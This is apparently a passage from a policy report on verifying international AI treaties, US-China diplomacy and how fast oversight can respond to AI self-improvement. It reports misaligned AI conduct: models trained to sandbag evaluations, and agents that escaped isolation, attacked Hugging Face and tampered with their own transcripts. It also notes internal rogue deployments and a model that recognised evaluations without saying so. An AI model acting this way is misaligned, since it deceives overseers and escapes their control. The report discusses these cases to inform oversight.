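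Algorithmic ideas are the hardest to police because one may fit on a single page, and a researcher can memorize it and take it to another country. Inspectors might find a large run that used a forbidden method, but the method could have spread by then.

### Checking a 60-day waiting period

Suppose a treaty bars developers from using a new frontier model for capability research for 60 days after training it. A company finishes training a model on 1 March, and a foreign inspector wants to be sure the company complies until 30 April.

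The inspector first needs to confirm when training ended. Sensors would probably detect thousands of chips finishing a long job, and the company could hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of the finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. To stop the company from prolonging training while its researchers use an unfinished version, the treaty could apply the waiting period separately to every saved copy.

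If the rule covers only significantly better models, the inspector also has to test this model, and the company could train it to score badly. Harack and colleagues list this practice, called sandbagging, as an open-ended challenge in evaluating models.

Even if the inspector solves both problems, he can't just check that nobody runs the model, because the company may still use it for safety work and perhaps sell it to customers. He has to find any research use among the permitted uses.

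Sensors could miss the forbidden work because it needs so few chips. The 10,000 AI researchers in the earlier compute example would need only about 500 H100s to write their output. If the company has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s and the sensors are accurate to 1%, the margin of error is 5,000 chips. The forbidden work could be several times larger and still fall within that margin.

The inspector could ask for logs of the model's work and have software in the jointly verified data centre sort them. That might expose an agent that spent weeks rewriting the code for the next training run. It would work less well for safety research that also makes models more capable, because two honest inspectors could disagree about how to classify that research even after reading the complete logs.

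The company could also have the new model write practice problems during permitted work and train an older model on them. The older model would then do the forbidden research without technically breaking the rule. Harack and colleagues list this kind of data-based distillation as another open-ended challenge.

Finally, an employee could copy the model to an undeclared site. Five hundred H100s need less than a megawatt, including cooling, so they would be harder to spot than a 100-megawatt data centre. The inspector would have to rely on chip records, intelligence or whistleblowers to find the site.

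Today someone might well reveal a violation, because human researchers choose the experiments and would notice which model they were using. But if AI took over more of the research, a company could break the rule with fewer people involved. Interviews and whistleblowing, the checks that governments could use soonest, would therefore become much less useful as self-improvement advanced.

These weaknesses matter less if there is little to gain by cheating. When each new model is 30% faster at research than the last, a 60-day wait adds only about 14 days to a 60-day cycle, as in the earlier example. If cheating to save those two weeks were worth 3.3 instead of 4 in the payoff example, a 13% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. If each new model doubled the pace of research, cheating would save about 30 days a cycle. The temptation to cheat would grow as the loop sped up, while fewer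 people would be there to report a violation.

### Treaty designs

The most restrictive detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) states that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes halting dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without such risks.

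The draft agreement would cap the number of operations in a training run, and inspectors would track chips and check how people used them. It would also ban research that moves towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A method for training a large model on scattered home computers might be banned for making verification harder, even if it made no model more capable, because inspectors could no longer rely on finding large data centres.

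A stricter limit is harder to check. At 40% of peak speed, 5,000 H100s running for three months perform about 1.6×10^25 operations, roughly the scale Baker and colleagues had in mind. If a treaty set its limit at 10^24 operations, 1,000 H100s could reach it in about a month, so inspectors would have to watch many more sites.

The research ban covers more of the self-improvement loop than a limit on training does, but it depends on judging what research is for. Scher, who co-wrote the draft agreement, acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that it is difficult to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They add that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

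*Proving the Negative* examines a more modest bargain between the United States and China. Each would declare any training run above a set size on covered chips and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to stop training. Both might want the warning this provides if they expect the race to continue and doubt that a small lead would last. Other countries would also have to cooperate because they host chips and cloud services.

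Countries could agree on this more easily than on MIRI's draft, but it would give less warning of self-improvement than of a big new model, because a laboratory could double the pace of its research between declared runs. They could also agree to declare when a company met its self-improvement threshold, though the first country to do so would reveal to its rival that it was ahead.

#### Sharing reports of incidents

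An even looser arrangement is a hotline for AI accidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a call. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other, and would probably have to assign technical staff.

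A government can use a hotline to share only the incidents it knows about, and American law does not yet require companies to report much. Neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

A working hotline would help if an escaped agent looked like a deliberate attack by the other country. It would reveal little about self-improvement, because it would be used to report accidents, and a doubling in the pace of research is not an accident. It would help a later treaty indirectly, by letting officials get to know one another, agree on terms and find out whether the other side reported bad news promptly.

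### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification made extraordinary cooperation on nuclear weapons possible and could also make it possible to cooperate on the pace of automated AI development. Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which became possible after governments found new ways to verify missiles.

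The comparison with nuclear arms control works best for large training runs, which need many advanced chips. Like enriched uranium, these chips come from a few expensive plants, and inspectors can count them. Rivals that distrusted each other still accepted nuclear inspections when both feared what would happen without them.

Nuclear history also shows that the amount of inspection is a political choice. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismograph readings could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. If there had been 20 doubtful readings a year (an invented figure), any one of them would have had a 15% chance of being inspected with three inspections and a 35% chance with seven. Neither side could determine by measurement which number was enough, and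 each visit was also an opportunity to spy. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

A similar compromise on AI might limit large training runs but exclude internal research because it is harder to inspect. Such an agreement would be worth having, but it would leave much of the self-improvement loop unregulated.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to inspecting AI than it was to inspecting nuclear tests. A visitor to a test site can look for signs of an explosion without learning how to build the bomb. To judge whether a model has done forbidden research, an inspector may need to see the code and results, which a competitor would want to steal. *Proving the Negative* warns that better AI analysis makes this worse, because an inspector can infer more from the same data. The jointly verified data centre is meant to solve this problem, but someone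 still has to build it and persuade both governments that it has no hidden channel for leaking data.

The nuclear comparison also weakens over time because the compute needed for a given AI ability falls several-fold every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not. Negotiation is also slow. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that separate treaties set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, the non-proliferation regime and later arms reductions. The 1991 START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation. An AI agreement that took half as long could arrive after a slow takeoff had finished.

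China's nuclear policy is a discouraging precedent. Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reports that China won't discuss limits on its arsenal of about 600 warheads while the United States has about 5,000. But this year Chinese officials raised the idea of reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. The talks remain informal, but they suggest China may accept some openness before it accepts any limit.

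### Diplomacy so far

The United States and China took a first step in September 2026 by announcing a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost the same except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Neither announcement mentions inspections or limits on development.

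Before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods for testing AI and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would help with verification, because inspectors from both countries would need to agree on how capable a model is.

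The leaders met on 19 November. China's account recorded a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether the dialogue also held its own session. On 20 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. The agreement also concerns weapons, an area where Harack and colleagues expect verification to remain limited even after five years of serious work.

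The United States had tightened its rules on remote access to chips only three days before the summit. Amodei supports both parts of this policy, safety coordination with China and strict export controls. Fist and colleagues also want to extend the American lead, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. That leverage may persuade China to negotiate, but if Salib is right, China will not sign an agreement that preserves the American lead. American negotiators would then have to offer China something in return for slowing down, such as monitored access to chips or a share of the benefits.

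The Chinese and American governments share some worries. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists recursive self-improvement among its risks, along with models that deceive evaluators or escape test environments. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that the framework is only guidance. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator has a right to ongoing access during development. American law contains no such right either, so neither country has permanent inspectors whose findings it could share with the other.

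The United Nations Scientific Advisory Board has produced a brief on verifying frontier AI. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the brief defines verification as independent confirmation of how a system was trained, what it can do and whether safety testing was done properly. This definition covers a finished model better than the research that produced it. The brief is also only advisory, so it does not require any country to allow verification.

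Britain has set out the most ambitious timetable. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, warned that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

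Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* lists his four aims: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit with protection against misuse. The independent checks come closest to verification, but Burnham has not said who would carry them out or what would happen to a country that refused.

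He accepted that the world can't wait until the summit to act. The British institute found that, as of February, the length of cyber tasks AI can complete on its own was doubling in under five months. At that rate, AI could handle tasks more than five times as long by the time the leaders met.

An agreement would also need American support. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but added that "we have to watch it". He and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

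## Whether oversight can keep pace with a gradual rise in capability

The G20 summit where Burnham hopes to sign a compact is almost a year away. Whether that is a long wait depends on how fast AI improves before then. Overseers have to notice a change, confirm it, decide how to respond and act, and capability keeps growing while they work. For example, a two-year takeoff would be too fast for overseers who need three years to complete these steps.

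### Delays measured in doublings

METR dates the start of Anthropic's faster progress to October 2025 but published this finding on 5 November 2026, about 13 months later. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it doubled three and a quarter times, growing to about 9.5 times its starting length, before the public learned of the speed-up.

The table repeats the calculation for METR's 11 weeks of work at Anthropic and for a legislature that takes a year to pass a law.

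| Delay | Growth if task length doubles every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11-week assessment | 1.8-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| One year of lawmaking | 16-fold | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 13 months from speed-up to published finding | 20-fold | 9.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 25 months, if lawmakers start only after the finding | 320-fold | 76-fold | 12-fold |

A year is an optimistic estimate for passing a law. California took about that long to pass SB 53 after the 2024 veto of SB 1047, and Congress has passed none of its bills on frontier models.

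The doubling times come from METR's time-horizon tests. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, gives an average of six months since 2019 and cites analysts who find about four months since 2024. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that the doubling time was roughly seven months at first and has been roughly three since 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's early sign of a speed-up was based on only six models. The paper forecasts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of compute spending.

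The longest tasks are the hardest to score. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that when METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. Nobody knows how task length relates to danger, so a 9.5-fold rise in task length doesn't mean AI became 9.5 times harder to control.

Most of the 13 months passed before METR began its study on 12 August, ten months after the speed-up began. METR published the study a week after finishing it. Anthropic had set up the study earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, according to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat. Some of the wait was unavoidable, because a change in a trend becomes visible only after several new models.

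An overseer can also work backward from a deadline to find how much delay is tolerable. Suppose an alarm goes off when AI can do a day's work (8 hours), and safeguards have to be ready before it can do a month's (about 160 hours). AI would cross that 20-fold gap in about 13 months if task length doubles every three months, 17 months if it doubles every four, and 30 months if it doubles every seven. If confirming the change takes 13 months and legislating takes another 12, the total of 25 months is quick enough only in the slowest case. Setting the alarm at four hours instead of eight allows one more doubling time, but it also makes false alarms more likely.

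### What AI researchers expected in 2025

Field calls this problem "adaptation lag", a widening gap between how fast AI advances and how fast institutions can understand and respond to it. The term comes from interviews he conducted in August and September 2025, reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Of the 25 interviewees, 11 worked or had worked at a frontier AI company, nine were at universities, and five came from other companies and nonprofits.

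| View | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research is among the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 of 25 |
| It makes other AI risks worse | 18 of 25 |
| AI could outpace people's ability to understand or control it | 17 of 25 |
| Some doubt about explosive growth | 16 of 25 |
| Present trends will lead to AI that can match human AI researchers | 12 of the 21 who gave a clear view |
| Companies will keep models capable of AI research to themselves | 10 of the 20 who gave a clear view |

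The counts of worried and doubtful researchers overlap, so at least 11 people held both views. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. (On secrecy, the paper's abstract gives a higher figure: 17 of 25 expected advanced models to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.)

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they discussed self-improvement regularly and their leaders encouraged it. One PhD student said raising the subject at a university could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some interviewees thought the views differed because company researchers had watched AI beat expectations at close range. Others pointed out that people who already believe in automated research are more likely to join these companies,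 and that the companies also have an incentive to impress investors.

The interviewees split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. One objection was that a precise limit is easy to enforce but stops matching the risk it is meant to capture. Another was that a limit set too early blocks useful work, while one set too late is useless. Five people clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits. Field's essay says the interviewees "universally agreed" that governments need more visibility and more capacity, but the counts in the paper don't establish that consensus.

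These interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many across the field hold each view. Field and his co-authors invited 182 people, and only 14% accepted. They found seven of the 25 participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", and another ten through referrals and their own contacts, so the sample probably leans towards people who already took the idea seriously. Field coded the interviews alone, and Claude classified the answers for the charts.

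### What a slow rise gives overseers

A gradual rise in capability lets accidents happen while they are still small. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were supposed to be working in isolation from one another. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the company and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training twice, Anthropic had promised to bring in evaluators, and six companies had signed the White House Accord. This was a fast response to an incident that did little tangible damage, but none of these measures is legally binding.

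An accurate warning evidently did less to improve the companies' monitoring than a later accident did. In May, METR published a study based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the study concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Two months later, OpenAI failed to notice its own agents' attack until the victim had begun tracking it.

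A slow takeoff also gives people several chances to correct a bad rule. Between the acceleration study and the October agreement, Anthropic gave up its power to veto most of what METR might publish. It can lengthen its 14-day waiting period if the experiment goes well. But Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause when it revised its policy, so a slow takeoff can also give companies time to weaken their rules.

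New institutions have appeared quickly by normal standards, but AI has moved faster. At the end of 2024, according to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), California had just rejected AI regulation and METR's time-horizon benchmark did not exist. California now has a law in force, and METR has staff inside Anthropic. OpenAI's o1, the best model available at the end of 2024, had a time horizon of 41 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, 14 months later, had one of about 12 hours.

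AI may be able to speed up oversight too. In Hyperdimensional, Ball points out that every frontier company's safety strategy already relies on AI to monitor agents, improve security and do alignment research. Chan, Winter and colleagues think attack and defence might keep pace with each other in cybersecurity, since AI can accelerate both. They are less hopeful about biology, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time.

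In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) expects AI to help capability research far more than alignment research. A computer can score a programming test, but researchers have no comparable score for whether a model is honest. Models can also recognise tests. Lermen cites Anthropic's examination of Mythos Preview, in which probes of the model's internal activity found signs in 29% of transcripts that it knew it was being evaluated, but it said so in only about 1%.

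Lermen calculates that 10,000 agents, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, would write about 10,000 times as much as 1,000 full-time researchers could read. At 100 tokens a second, they would write about 1,000 times as much. Human auditors could check a random sample, but AI reviewers would have to do most of the searching for a single dangerous piece of work.

### Why the extra time may not help

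Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that there is no fire alarm for advanced AI. People in a room filling with smoke look at one another before they move, and an alarm lets them leave without fear of looking foolish. He doubted that any advance in AI would have the same effect, because experts would keep disagreeing about what it meant.

The events of 2025 and 2026 mostly support him. Field's interviewees named milestones that would signal rapid self-improvement, and in August 2026 Field listed some that AI had passed, none of which led governments to act. For example, papers by the company Sakana's "AI Scientist" passed peer review at a workshop. AI also achieved top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though at least one interviewee already knew of that result.

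METR's November finding came closer to an alarm, but people still interpreted it in opposite ways. Ball reports that some prominent members of the AI safety community said it made them feel physically ill, while some researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were sceptical. The estimate was uncertain enough to allow both reactions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models were less tuned to benchmarks than others. CSET had warned that an intelligence explosion might be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

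People may also get used to warnings. Lermen notes that people who watch a reliable automated process tend to stop checking it, and that false alarms make this worse. Transformer described a related problem in December 2025: many improvements no longer mattered to the average ChatGPT user and showed up mainly in coding agents, which few politicians or journalists use. Companies still respond to serious incidents, however. OpenAI paused more of its work in September than it had in August.

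Companies slowed down in 2026 despite competition, but competition helped keep the slowdowns short. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is about a third of a four-month doubling, even assuming all progress stops during the delay. A longer delay would test whether Anthropic will accept falling behind.

Outsiders' view of what AI can do is also out of date. METR's May study, as Metavert summarises it, found that public models could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours 80% of the time, and estimated that the companies' internal models could probably manage three to four hours. That gap is 1 to 1.5 doublings, so at a four-month doubling time, an alarm based on public models would go off four to six months later than one based on internal models.

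Finally, people might lose control without any event that calls for a response. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that as AI takes over more work and decisions, companies and governments will depend less on people and have less reason to serve their interests. Each handover could look reasonable. People at Anthropic and OpenAI still set research priorities, which suggests that this shift hasn't gone far in AI research. But a slow takeoff doesn't protect against this kind of loss and may even help hide it, because the change from one year to the next looks small.

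### Dean Ball's case against a ban

Ball worries that fear of self-improvement will lead governments to treat any use of AI in AI research as dangerous. He compares this with the climate movement, which in his view began by opposing carbon emissions and came to oppose energy use and growth in general. A ban would give up large benefits, he argues, because the abilities that make AI risky also make it useful. A model that understands biology well enough to be dangerous could also help to cure diseases, and one that finds holes in software lets people fix them. Banning AI from AI research would also take away tools that safety researchers need.

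In the same essay, he supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI development worldwide. He also wants the largest companies to host outside evaluators, have their safety practices audited, and disclose worrying incidents even when they cause no material harm.

This is a strong argument against a ban, but time would still be a problem. If AI doubles the pace of research while people direct every step, they have half as long to respond to each new capability, and Ball himself expects that weak recursion could bring unusually rapid gains. The change to strong recursion may also not be obvious when it comes. A company could hand decisions over to AI one kind at a time, so an evaluator would need to be watching those decisions before the last kind was handed over.

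### Acting late and preparing early

Regulation can still help if it starts late. Suppose the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, and a new rule would slow this to every eight months. Over two years, task length would grow 64-fold without the rule, 8-fold if the rule started immediately, about 23-fold if it started after a year, and about 38-fold if it started after 18 months. The harm from waiting could be greater than these figures suggest, because by then fewer people may understand the research well enough to enforce the rule.

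Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to make preparations and use them as evidence arrives. They warn that it may be too late to act once an intelligence explosion begins. The preparations below shorten different parts of the delay.

| Preparation | What it speeds up | Main cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Standing access for evaluators | Noticing and confirming a change | Staff time, and less trust in the next warning |
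| Actions agreed in advance | Deciding what to do | Research lost while the action lasts |
| Emergency powers that expire | Getting legal authority to act | Research lost across the industry, and possible abuse of power |

Standing access is the cheapest option. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. A permanent team costs more than a single study, but it doesn't have to negotiate access each time a question comes up. Chan, Winter and colleagues point to the resident inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at power plants. Field suggests that CAISI could also run its own task-horizon benchmark and regularly interview AI researchers anonymously, so that Congress would not have to rely on press releases to learn about advances.

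False alarms would be common if evaluators checked often. Suppose they test five companies every quarter, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a doubling. They would run 20 tests a year and get one false alarm on average. Requiring two positive results in a row would cut this to about one every 20 years if the errors were independent, but successive tests share much of the same data, so the improvement would be smaller. Waiting for the second test would also delay detection by three months, during which task length grows about 1.7-fold if it doubles every four months.

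Whether one false alarm a year is tolerable depends on the response to it. A company and its regulator could agree beforehand that a first positive result triggers fuller logs and an outside review, and that a confirmed one triggers a 60-day waiting period. If the confirmed result turned out to be wrong, the wait would have set the company back about two weeks in each development cycle, in the earlier example of models that each make research 30% faster. Agreeing on the steps early also avoids negotiating them while a valuable model sits unused. However, the agreed action may not fit the problem, since a waiting period, for example, would do little about agents that had already escaped.

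Emergency powers are for cases that prior agreements don't cover. A legislature could allow an agency to stop specified research for 30 days, with the order lapsing unless lawmakers renewed it. The government could then act in a few days instead of spending a year passing a law. A false alarm would do much more harm than under a voluntary agreement, because every company under the order could lose a month of research while foreign rivals continued theirs. A government might also abuse the power to favour one company. An expiry date limits both kinds of damage, but only if renewal is difficult. Lawmakers could require a larger majority for each extension, and the agency could stop particular jobs at a data centre instead of a company's whole research programme.

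Preparations of this kind could have shortened the response to Anthropic's speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that, even on public models alone, one could argue that progress took a step up with Mythos, whose preview version appeared in April 2026. An evaluator already inside the company might have reported a possible acceleration then. If an agreed response had followed within a month, the delay since October would have been about seven months, and task length would have grown 3.4-fold instead of 9.5-fold. Because the evidence in April would have been weaker than METR's was in November, the agreed response would have had to be something the company could accept even if the report proved wrong, such as fuller logging and an outside review.
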